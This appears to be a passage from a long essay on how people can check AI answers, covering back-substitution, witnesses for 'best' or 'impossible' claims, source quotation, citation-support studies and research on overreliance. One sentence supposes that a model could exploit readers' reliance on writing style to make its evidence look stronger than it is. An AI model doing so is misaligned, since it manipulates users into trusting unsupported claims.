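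Among students who try a simple case, the more experienced ones choose more useful ones. In *Comparison of evaluation strategies in physics problem solving*, Akinyemi, Thompson and Loverude asked pairs of students to evaluate formulas for the speeds of two skaters after a collision. First-year students put in exact masses, such as 2 kg and 5 kg. Third-year students put in ratios, such as one skater being 100 times as heavy as the other. The ratio is more useful because few people know what should happen with 2 kg and 5 kg, but it is easy to picture the much heavier skater carrying on almost as if nothing had happened.

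Judging a case seems to be easier than choosing one. In a newsletter article on their mechanics course, Gire, Emigh and colleagues report that most students could compute a special case and interpret the result, but some still needed to learn how to choose a good one. For *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving*, Eichenlaub and Redish (2018) interviewed students from an introductory course for life scientists and prompted them to examine extreme cases. The students connected the equations with their physical intuition, and some later applied the strategy to new problems without a prompt. The researchers were looking for examples of good reasoning, so the interviews show that beginners can reason this way but not how often they would.

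These results support leaving the choice of case to the model and the judgment to the user. In the electromagnetism course described in *Physikspezifische Betrachtungsweisen zur Förderung des Formelverständnisses* (Hofmann, Klein and colleagues, 2025), the exercises at first told students which case to examine, and students chose their own only later in the term. Most coped well. But when asked whether the formula was physically plausible, many wrote only "plausible", "fits" or a tick, without saying what they had expected. *Prompting Special-Case Analysis in Classical Mechanics*, a 2019 conference talk, reports a similar result and describes it as surprising. Students defended their cases in various ways, but few went on to judge whether the answer was correct.

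Approving a result takes no effort, so a user who receives a case with its result already worked out may approve it without thinking. A model could instead describe the case, have the user predict the result, and only then show what the solution gives. None of these studies tested this approach, and all of them involved physics students, most of whom were checking their own work.

One exception is a course that Hofmann and colleagues describe, in which students examined a fictional classmate's faulty derivation. They had to choose a slope for which they already knew what the acceleration should be and explain whether the classmate's formula made sense there. Someone checking an AI's answer is in a similar position. By the end of the course, the students understood the strategies better and were better at solving problems, but they had been taught how to choose a case, and most lay users have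 not been.

Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* that language models can analyse a special case when told to but seldom find a useful one unprompted. They give no measurements for this, and newer models may well do better. A developer could also instruct the model to look for a case. It is harder to find a case that a wrong answer would fail and that a person without training could judge.

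### Putting the answer back

*Back-substitution* puts the answer into the original question, rather than a special case of it, to see whether every stated condition holds. Suppose a theatre sells 120 tickets, some at £9 and the rest at £5, and takes £880. How many of each did it sell? A model answers 70 at £9 and 50 at £5. The user adds 70 and 50 to get 120, then adds £630 and £250 to get £880, so both conditions hold.

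If the model had answered 65 and 55, the number of tickets would still be 120, but the takings would be £585 plus £275, or £860, instead of £880. If it had answered 75 and 41, the takings would be correct, but the theatre would have sold only 116 tickets. A user who checked just one condition could accept one of these wrong answers.

A user can put the answer back into the question without knowing how to set up or solve the equations. Errors in the model's working can't affect this check, because the user never looks at the working. This is a large advantage over reading through a solution. The user also doesn't have to choose a case to try, because the question supplies the conditions.

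Back-substitution also works on the kettle, though it takes more steps. A 2,000-watt kettle supplies about 628,000 joules in 314 seconds. Dividing by 1.5 kg and by 4,186 joules per kilogram per degree gives a rise of 100 degrees. The water started at 20 °C, so it would end at 120 °C instead of 100 °C, and error C fails the check. The table compares this check with three of the tests above.

| Error | Double the water | Double the power | Water already at 100 °C | Answer put back into the question |
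|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: multiplying by the power | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| B: 1,500 for the mass | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| C: rise of 100 degrees | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| D: heat capacity of ice | missed | missed | missed | caught only with the right heat capacity |

Errors B and D each multiply every answer by a fixed number. That leaves ratios unchanged, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so no special case or proportionality test in the table catches them. Back-substitution catches B because the user takes the mass of 1.5 kg from the question, but it may miss D because the question doesn't give the heat capacity. With the correct value for water, D's answer of 126 seconds would heat the water only to about 60 °C. But a user who copies the value for ice from the model's solution gets exactly 100 °C, so the wrong answer passes the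 check.

### When a pass proves the answer right

An answer that passes this check is correct if the conditions cover everything the question asks. The ticket puzzle asks for two numbers that meet two conditions, and only 70 and 50 do. Replacing a £5 ticket with a £9 one keeps the total at 120 tickets but adds £4 to the takings, so only one mixture brings in £880.

Without the total of 120, the check would prove much less. Twenty combinations of £9 and £5 tickets add up to £880, including 5 and 167 or 95 and 5, and each would pass. A check also proves less when a question has several answers and asks for all of them. If someone asks on which days three colleagues are all free, and the model answers Tuesday, the user can confirm Tuesday from the three calendars but would also have to check Thursday to know whether the model was right to leave it out.

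Some conditions are so obvious that the question doesn't state them. If the takings were £882, then 70.5 tickets at £9 and 49.5 at £5 would satisfy both equations, but a theatre can't sell half a ticket. The user has to notice this, because the arithmetic won't show it.

A pass also proves little if the model misread the question and the user checks against the model's version of it. Suppose adult tickets are £9, child tickets are £5, and the question is how many children came. A model might solve the equations correctly but answer 70, which is the number of adults, when the right answer is 50. Putting 70 and 50 back into the equations would not reveal the error. To find it, the user has to go back to the original wording and try 70 children and 50 adults, which gives £350 plus £450, or £800, instead of the correct £880. A model that offers back-substitution should therefore quote the user's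 conditions instead of restating them.

Claims that something is the "best" or "only" answer are harder to check, because they concern every alternative. A user can confirm that a proposed train journey exists and costs €84, but this doesn't show that no cheaper journey exists. The user would have to repeat the search, unless the model can provide something else that rules out the alternatives.

### Evidence for "best" and "impossible"

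Certifying algorithms, such as the one that proved 18 to be the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, produce extra output that lets a user check the answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (2011), a survey by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, calls this output a *witness*. A witness can also support a claim that something is impossible, which can't be checked by putting the answer back into the question because there is no answer to put back.

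One of their introductory examples is splitting a network into two groups so that no two connected points are in the same group. This is like a host seating guests at two tables so that no two people who have quarrelled share a table. If a program finds a seating plan, the host can check it by going through the list of quarrels and confirming that each pair is apart. If the program answers that no plan exists, the host can't check this by trying every arrangement. But the program can name, say, Anna, Ben and Chloe, who have all quarrelled with one another. With only two tables, two of them must share one, so no plan can work.

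The witness is always a ring with an odd number of people, sometimes more than three, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. Going round the ring, the host has to alternate between the tables, and because the number is odd, the last person ends up at the same table as the first, with whom they have quarrelled. The host only needs to know who has quarrelled with whom and to follow this argument.

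Witnesses can support "best" claims in a similar way. Suppose a model gives a three-hour plan for making dinner, with the claim that no plan could be shorter. The plan shows that three hours is enough. To show that less time wouldn't be, the answer can explain that the bread has to rise for two hours, bake for 40 minutes and cool for 20, in that order. Those steps take three hours however many cooks help. The user can challenge this evidence, for example by asking whether the bread really needs two hours to rise, but doesn't have to consider every possible schedule.

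Some claims have no witness that a person could read. An alternative, which Blum and Kannan proposed in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), is a checker that can test a program's answer by running the program on other inputs. The checker must pass a program that is correct on every input, and it must very probably reject a wrong answer to the original question, whatever the mistake. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be faster than any known way of solving the problem, so that it couldn't just repeat the work.

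Suppose a program reports that two wiring diagrams show different circuits. The checker picks one diagram at random, redraws it with the parts shuffled, and asks the program whether the result shows the same circuit as the first diagram. If the two circuits are different, a correct program can always tell. But if they are the same, the redrawn diagram doesn't show which one it came from, so the program can only guess which one the checker picked, and it is wrong half the time. The chance that a program that is wrong about the circuits passes 20 rounds is about one in a million.

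This guarantee is much stronger than that of the kettle tests, which catch some mistakes and always miss others. But it depends on a mathematical property that most questions people ask a chatbot don't have, and a lay user would need software to run the rounds. For everyday questions, a model should take the more practical approach of attaching a witness wherever a short one exists.

### Watching a program run

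People increasingly ask models for programs and spreadsheet formulas, and the natural way to check these is to run them on an input and look at the result. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this is easier when people can see the values at every step. The researchers combined an AI assistant with a live programming display, which continuously shows what each line produces as the code is edited. They recruited 15 students and two professional engineers. Eight of the 17 used the display, while the other nine had to run the code and print any values themselves.

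Participants had ten minutes for each of two main tasks, and for each task they could choose from five AI-written programs. One task was to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a text, returning the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. None of the five programs did this correctly. The other was to calculate statistics from a table of dogs, filling in missing values with the average for dogs of the same size. Two of the five programs for this task were correct.

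In the letter task, whether a test exposes a mistake depends on the input. A program that ignores the rule about ties still gets "papaya" right, because "pa" occurs more often than any other pair. In "banana", "an" and "na" both occur twice. The rule makes "an" the right answer, so a program that returns the last of the tied pairs wrongly gives "na". The researchers' text did contain a tie, but it was too long for participants to see this at a glance.

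Three of the nine people without the display accepted a wrong program in the letter task, and three of the nine ran out of time in the dog task before they had judged the programs. Nobody with the display did either. But in each task, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five (*p* = 0.206), so the study doesn't establish that the display prevents such failures. Ferdowsi and colleagues are more confident that easier checking leads to more accurate judgments. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how long they took or how confident they were.

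Of the three participants who accepted a wrong program, one never ran it, and the other two ran only one program each and didn't notice the tie. One of them relied partly on a comment in the code that said ties were resolved alphabetically, but the code below it didn't do that. Five of the eight people with the display found the problem by noticing in the intermediate values that two pairs had the same count. Only one person without the display found it that way.

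The display also made the dog task less work. People who had it spent 14 percent of their time in the panel listing the suggested programs, compared with 30 percent for the others, and reported less mental demand, effort and frustration. It had no such benefit in the letter task, where many participants with the display went on to try to repair the program, which takes more than seeing that a value is wrong.

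Participants also explained that the dog program only had to work for the table in front of them, while the letter program had to work for any text. A user can check the output for a single table against its data, and five people with the display did so by recalculating figures such as the average of particular cells. Running a program that has to handle any input checks only one of the possible inputs at a time.

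These programmers could have written the code themselves, so the results are weak evidence about lay users. A spreadsheet may suit lay users better, because it already shows the result for every row and they can work out one or two rows by hand. As in the kettle example, they have to choose the right row. If a shop charges a fee on bills more than 30 days overdue, a formula that wrongly includes day 30 will still be correct for bills 10 or 50 days overdue. Only a bill exactly 30 days overdue will reveal the error, and a model that writes the formula could point users to that row.

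## Errors that pass every check, and what outside sources add

Suppose a user runs every check described so far on the same kettle answer. They write out the units, compare the size with a kettle they know, try the simple cases, and put the answer back into the question. Errors A, B and C each fail at least one check, but error D passes all four.

| Error | Units written out | Size, with a bound of 1 to 20 minutes | Simple cases (double the water, double the power, start at 100 °C) | Answer put back, using the solution's heat capacity |
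|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: multiplying by the power | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| B: 1,500 for the mass | caught if the mass is in grams | caught | missed | caught |
| C: rise of 100 degrees | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| D: heat capacity of ice | missed | missed | missed | missed |

Error D's answer, 126 seconds, is in the right units, and two minutes is a believable time for a kettle. Doubling the water doubles the time, as it should. Putting the answer back into the problem also seems to confirm it if the user copies the heat capacity of ice from the solution, because the user then applies the same wrong constant in both directions and the errors cancel.

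A check can catch an error only if the check doesn't contain the same error. That is also why a range calculated with a faulty formula can't reveal the fault, and why a user who copies the model's misreading of a question will confirm the wrong answer. Even a check that is free of the error can miss it. For example, the size check doesn't use the heat capacity, and it misses error D only because the bound is so wide.

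### What a pass is worth

Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers are wrong, and a check passes 99 percent of the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 9,500 are right and 500 are wrong. The check passes 9,405 of the right answers and 200 of the wrong ones, so about 2.1 percent of the answers that pass are wrong. It fails 95 right answers and 300 wrong ones, so about 76 percent of the answers that fail are wrong. A failure is a strong warning, but almost a quarter of failed answers are right, so it makes sense to repeat the arithmetic before rejecting an answer.

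A second check helps only if it catches errors that the first one missed.

| Answers | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Passed one check | 9,405 | 200 | 2.1% |
| Passed a second, independent check as well | 9,311 | 80 | 0.9% |
| Passed the first check twice | 9,405 | 200 | 2.1% |

*Independent* means here that the second check treats the answers that passed the first one just like any others. It still catches 60 percent of the wrong ones and still rejects 1 percent of the right ones. For a check with catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, each independent pass then multiplies the odds of an error by the same factor:

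$$\frac{1-c}{1-f} = \frac{0.40}{0.99} \approx 0.40.$$

Repeating the first check catches no more errors, because the 200 wrong answers that passed it will pass again. Most pairs of checks fall in between. If the second check caught only 20 percent of the errors that got past the first, 160 wrong answers would remain, or about 1.7 percent.

Errors like D also limit how much adding checks can help. Suppose 100 of the 500 wrong answers contain a wrong constant that every check reuses. Even if the checks caught the other 400 and never rejected a right answer, about 1 percent of the answers that passed would still be wrong.

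People commonly check an answer a second time by asking the model again, but this often comes close to repeating the first check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then answer the same questions again using follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, and one reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer. The sample is small, but a model that has learned something false will probably repeat it.

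Looking elsewhere can also fail to provide an independent check. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant built into Microsoft's web browser. When participants checked its facts, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used.

### Quoting a source

The user can't work out the heat capacity of water from the question, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal that 2,100 is the wrong number. The same is true of a tax rate, a drug dose, or the share of an estate that the law reserves for a widow. To check facts like these, the user has to compare them with something outside the answer.

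One participant in the ChatGPT sessions ran into an error of this kind. The question was how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if each square gets twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size and calculated from there. The participant first judged the answer correct and found the mistake only after looking at sources.

In an early attempt to build sources into answers, the AI company DeepMind trained a language model called GopherCite to search the web, answer questions and quote a passage in support, or else to reply that it didn't know (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). Asked how often Lake Placid had hosted the Winter Olympics, the older model, Gopher, listed 1932, 1936 and 1980. GopherCite answered "two" and quoted a Wikipedia passage with the years 1932 and 1980, so a reader could check the answer at a glance. Human raters judged its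 answers correct and well supported about 80 percent of the time for factual questions and 67 percent for questions that asked for an explanation. But when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. The quotation was genuine and matched the answer, but a quotation can show only that a source makes a claim, not that the claim is true.

A genuine quotation can also mislead if it is too short. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) includes the claim that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating as much energy as went into building it. The claim comes from a meme that left out part of a passage. According to the full passage, a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so within three years. Context would expose error D as well. A model could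 accurately quote "2,100 joules per kilogram per degree" from a table of heat capacities, but a user who saw the whole row would see that the figure is for ice.

*Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”* (2026), a proposal posted online, recommends that models normally state facts by quoting sources. The model would look for the original source and answer with an exact passage from it, long enough for the reader to judge its meaning. It would name the passage's author, and one click would open the full document with the passage highlighted. A small, fast AI model would check that the quotation matches the source word for word. The answering model would label any conclusions of its own as inferences.

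The proposal sensibly leaves the comparison of two strings of text to software, which can do it every time because it requires no judgment. The reader only has to decide whether the passage supports the claim, which is a limited task as long as they understand the passage. They may not understand a statute or a medical paper, in which case the proposal would have the model write an explanation and check each claim in it against the sources.

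Replies to the proposal raise two problems. The first is that someone must already have stated the fact at a level the reader can follow, whereas people mostly want models to summarise, explain and reason. The second is copyright. One reply reports that Claude's chat interface had instructions to keep quotations under 15 words, which is often too short to include the context. The proposal gives good reasons for its design but includes no test on users, so the share of errors they would catch is unknown.

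### Linking figures to data

When the facts come from a table, a model can link each value to the cell that contains it. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presents SymGen, a system that does this. The user supplies the data, such as the statistics of a basketball game. The model writes the name of a cell instead of "Portland" or "30", and an ordinary program replaces the name with the cell's contents. Readers can hover over the value to see where it came from.

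The model cannot miscopy a figure this way, but it can still name the wrong cell. On the basketball data, more than 99 percent of its references were right. Searching the table afterwards for matching values found the right cell less than half the time, because many cells in a basketball table contain the same number.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues then tested whether the links help people find mistakes. Sixty participants each judged four game summaries, two with links and two without. The researchers had planted errors in some summaries by changing one number by no more than 2. With links, participants took about 20 percent less time, felt 5 percent more confident and found the task 14 percent easier, but they were no better at telling whether a summary contained an error.

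The links therefore made checking faster but didn't change the share of errors that participants caught. In Lijo's model of checking, people who can search faster also miss fewer errors, but these participants seem to have only saved time. That is still useful, although they became more confident without becoming more accurate.

Links also don't show whether the words around a figure are true. "Portland won with 30 rebounds" can contain a correctly copied 30 and still be false. MIT EECS's *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* points out that if the model names the wrong cell, the reader may never notice. For example, SymGen could correctly copy 2,100 from the row for ice in a table of heat capacities when the answer needed a different row. To catch the error, the user would have to hover over the number and read the label.

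Many figures aren't in any cell, because the model calculated them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the steps of an analysis. In its example, a chatbot reports that 31.3 percent of an online shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandon their purchase between the cart and the checkout. Hovering over the number shows that the chatbot subtracted the 36 percent of those visitors who reached the checkout from the 67.3 percent who put something in the cart. So 31.3 percent is a share of all those visitors. As a share of those who put something in the cart, the figure would be about 47 percent. A reader who saw only the chatbot's sentence couldn't tell which share it was.

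Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 people each, all of whom did some data analysis at work. In the first, every claim was correct, and participants rated the claims' accuracy from −3 to +3. The average rating was 0.93 for claims alone, 2.55 with the linked steps, and 2.44 with the program code that had produced the figures. More than half of the people who saw the code were beginners at programming or had never programmed, so they probably didn't check it and may have just found it reassuring.

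In the second experiment, four of the ten claims were wrong, and people who saw the linked steps rated the wrong claims lower than the others did. But the system had already marked those claims and the conflicting data in red. The result shows that people respond to a warning that comes with its evidence. It doesn't show that they would have found the errors in the linked steps by themselves. (A model could also rewrite its justification to include a fact-checker's annotations, which raises the same question.)

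### How explanations and sources change what people accept

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues compared explanations and sources directly. They asked 308 people eight yes-or-no style questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had known the answers. Each question came with an answer from an AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared these answers in advance, and half were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web themselves.

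Kim and colleagues report how often people agreed with Theta. Each question had only two possible answers, so those figures convert directly into catch rates and false alarm rates.

| Theta's answer came with | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| An explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| An explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

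Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a check should. In the two conditions without sources, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions where the wrong answer tends to look more plausible than the right one.

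People given only sources had the best catch rate in the table, but they still accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers. It isn't clear that a developer should leave out the explanation, because adding one to the sources made people accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones. If the same rates held for a model that was right more than about 57 percent of the time, users would end up with more correct answers overall if they got both sources and an explanation. They would also accept more of the model's errors, which matters if an error could do serious harm.

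Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For the question about Brazil, for example, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which puts roughly half the continent's people in Brazil. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose in the AI-written text and were not assigned at random, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, the result is encouraging for sanity checks, because a reader can compare 213 with 430 without knowing geography. It is also sobering that people accepted most of these answers when the numbers against them were in the same paragraph.

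Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked in all four of the questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked caught the error 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had sources and didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect other differences between the two groups. A few participants were suspicious of answers that had no sources, which would be a poor rule for a system that always supplies them. A separate study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026), found that people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time on every chatbot it tested.

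The extra click seems to be one of several reasons people skip checks. Warren and colleagues showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict, the system's certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that opened on the same page as the answer. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. This time, 64 percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

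Participants used the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent of the time when it was wrong. That gap is much wider than in the experiment with Theta, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. "Do more research" is an easier choice than committing to the opposite answer, and the certainty figure gave people another clue. Participants also had five minutes per claim and were told to treat the documents as reasonably reliable.

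One third of the participants saw an explanation of the verdict, one third saw an explanation of why the AI was uncertain, and the rest saw only the verdict and the percentage. Neither explanation significantly changed how often people relied on the AI, whether its verdict was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations may not cause overreliance when people have the evidence at hand. But explanations did reduce the share of participants who opened all the evidence, from 83 percent to between 55 and 57 percent. Some participants found explanations useful for catching the AI's mistakes, because they could see when an explanation didn't match the documents.

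Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, so participants tried to guess how good the sources were from the style of the writing. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A model could easily exploit this to make its evidence look strong, which is one reason to show who wrote a passage.

A shorter extract can do nearly as well as a full document. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, 162 members of the public checked facts that an AI had extracted from science articles, 30 percent of which were wrong. They had either the whole article, three paragraphs that a search program had picked out, or an AI's explanation of why the fact was right. From the *To Believe or Not To Believe* figures for accuracy and acceptance, one can work out approximate catch and false alarm rates:

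| Support | Time per judgment | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 seconds | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 seconds | about 40% | about 2% |

The paragraphs saved time without making people too trusting, but they led to more false alarms, perhaps because people rejected facts that the paragraphs didn't fully cover. People judged answers that combined material from several parts of an article most accurately when they had the whole article. A quotation is therefore a good way to check a single fact, but less useful for checking a summary.

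### Real sources that don't support the claim

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Sources in actual AI answers are often worse. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, a 2026 paper, reports that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses that models cite are fabricated. Software can catch many of these by trying to open the page. A real page that is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claim is harder to detect.

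Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how common this is. They had 14 models write research reports with citations, then tested whether each link opened, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim it was cited for. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of the links worked and more than 80 percent of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39 to 77 percent of the claims.

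A user who opens a link and sees that the page is about the right subject has therefore learned little about whether it supports the claim. For GPT-5.4, 93.7 percent of the sources were on topic, but only 47.7 percent supported the claim. That means at least 88 percent of the sources that didn't support their claims were on topic, so checking the topic alone would catch at most 12 percent of them.

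The rates depend heavily on the method. Onweller and colleagues used a language model as the judge, counted a claim as unsupported when the judgment was uncertain, and applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage. That probably makes the results look worse. The paper on fabricated addresses cites another benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78 to 94 percent, while *DeepTRACE* (2025) found 40 to 68 percent for three AI search engines. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports that about one claim in nine in the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results lacks support in the cited source. These studies cover different systems, and newer models may do better, but all of them found enough unsupported claims that a link alone is weak evidence.

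As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic, so a reader would have seen no sign of the decline.

Quoting the supporting sentence next to the claim would make such mismatches much easier to see, because the reader could compare the two without searching a whole page. It would not help if the source itself was wrong. To catch that kind of error, the reader needs a second source that reached the figure separately. If two websites copied the heat capacity of ice from the same mislabelled table, checking the second adds nothing.

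## Why people accept wrong answers even when checking is easy

In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) measured how often people check an answer without being prompted. They asked college students to help test a tutoring program that set short maths problems and provided an on-screen calculator. On some problems, the calculator showed a wrong answer. For example, a student working out how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994 would enter 1994 − 1942 and see 60 instead of 52.

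In the first of three experiments, the calculator added 15 percent to two answers. In the second, it added 120 percent to the same two answers, reversed the sign of a third answer and added 3 to a fourth. LaCour and colleagues counted students as suspicious if they entered the right answer instead of the calculator's or retyped the calculation. The table includes only students who used the calculator on that problem.

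| Problem | Correct answer | Displayed answer | Suspicious students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother's age | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| Price of one credit hour, if 12 cost $6,766 | $563.83 | $648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| Grandmother's age | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| Price of one credit hour | $563.83 | about $1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

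An easy check would catch each of these errors. Someone aged 60 in 1994 was born in 1934, not 1942. Twelve credit hours at $1,240 would cost nearly $15,000, more than twice what the student in the problem paid. Half of 0.9 can't be more than 0.9. Typing the calculation in again didn't help, because the calculator repeated its error. A chatbot may do the same when someone asks it the same question twice.

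Students who scored higher on numeracy tests were more likely to be suspicious in all three experiments, though they used the calculator just as often. Half of the students saw stories about grandmothers and tuition, and half saw bare calculations such as "1,994 minus 1,942". Students who saw the stories were much more likely to be suspicious when the calculator added 120 percent, but there was no clear difference when it added 15 percent. An answer of 114 looks ordinary as the difference between two four-digit numbers but is hard to believe as a grandmother's age. A model can help people notice such errors by stating its result in terms of the situation, as in "each credit hour costs $1,240", instead of leaving a number at the end of the working.

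But a story doesn't guarantee that people will think about the situation it describes. The schoolchildren who worked out a captain's age from the numbers of his sheep and goats had been given a story. Hofmann and colleagues connect that result with what the education researcher Schoenfeld called the suspension of sensemaking, in which learners set aside what they know about a situation once it becomes a maths exercise. Later research found the same habit in other age groups. The calculator problems were also exercises, so the students may have been less alert than they would be with a real tuition bill.

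In the third experiment, LaCour and colleagues offered the best performers a chance to win a $5 gift card. Students scored higher on the maths tests than in the earlier experiments, but they weren't significantly more suspicious of the calculator. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating it and seldom evaluated it afterwards. Students therefore notice an error mostly when the answer looks strange to them.

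### Students judging AI answers

A chatbot's wrong answer usually comes with reasons, which can make it look less strange. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023) gave 27 students with a background in physics four problems adapted from a physics olympiad and let them use ChatGPT 3.5. The students averaged about 1 point out of 12. They wrongly believed that nearly half of the solutions they reached with ChatGPT's help were correct. The researchers chose problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve directly, so the study shows how students respond to wrong answers but not how often they would meet them.

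Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, asked 102 physics students to rate four answers to each of three questions. The researchers labelled every answer as ChatGPT's, but they had written one answer to each question themselves as a correct sample solution. The other three came from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT and were wrong, incomplete or misleading.

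The hardest question, on a topic new to most of the students, was why scraps of paper in a stirred glass of water gather in the middle of the bottom. One of ChatGPT's answers attributed this to a "natural balancing of the currents", which would explain it just as well if the scraps had gathered at the edge. The detailed results show that students rated this answer's language as highly as the sample solution's but its accuracy significantly lower, although it came closer to the sample solution than any other ChatGPT answer in the study. The abstract says they rated the answer as highly as the sample solution, which is true only of its language.

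On the two easier questions, students who expected to do well themselves saw a larger difference in accuracy between the sample solution and the wrong answers, but this pattern did not appear on the hardest question. Students also tended to rate answers as more accurate when they liked the language. Like the students on the hardest question, lay users usually have little besides good writing to judge an answer by.

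In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) describe a harder test with a later model. Thirty students in a power engineering course at Georgia Tech had to find the errors in a solution by OpenAI's o1. The problem involved a circuit whose load drew between −36 and 60 units of a kind of power that does no useful work. The task was to choose two components and a switching rule to minimize the amount the source would still have to supply in the worst case.

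With o1's design, that amount could reach 48 units, twice as much as with the best design. The solution also gave the maximum as 60 or 96 units, which doesn't fit its own switching rule, and included the false claim that one "cannot do better". Eleven students found all three errors, twelve found one or two, and seven (23 percent) found none, even though their task was to look for errors. One student first tried the problem alone, got the same wrong answer as o1, and didn't know how to proceed.

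In the same course about a year and a half earlier, in autumn 2023, 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all of the errors in GPT-4's solution to a similar problem. That solution contained nearly a dozen errors, including a value a thousand times too large. The comparison is rough because the students and problems were different, but better models plausibly make errors that are rarer and harder to see. OpenAI's next model, o3, got both problems essentially right.

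In two studies from 2026, people still accepted wrong answers from chatbots. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who trusted the chatbot more gave less accurate answers when its first answer was wrong and more accurate ones when it was right. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, researchers planted misinformation in a chatbot's responses. The people least influenced by the misinformation tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying a response, while those most influenced kept returning to the chatbot's text. These are correlations, so teaching people to read the task carefully first might not make them better at catching errors.

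In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students report noticing false facts and invented references, which they can look up, more than other kinds of error. The researchers infer that subtle mistakes in reasoning go unnoticed. This is plausible, but the survey can't measure how often it happens, because students can't report errors they didn't notice.

### When a check is worth the effort

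Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. In its simplest form, the idea is that a person checks when

$$q \times c \times L > k,$$

where *q* is the share of answers the person expects to be wrong, *c* is the check's catch rate, *L* is what catching an error would save, and *k* is the cost of the check.

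Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an answer that was right about 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

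The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. A written path, such as "left, up, right", didn't help, presumably because following it was nearly as much work as solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth up to 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and up to 0.2 cents at the lower one.

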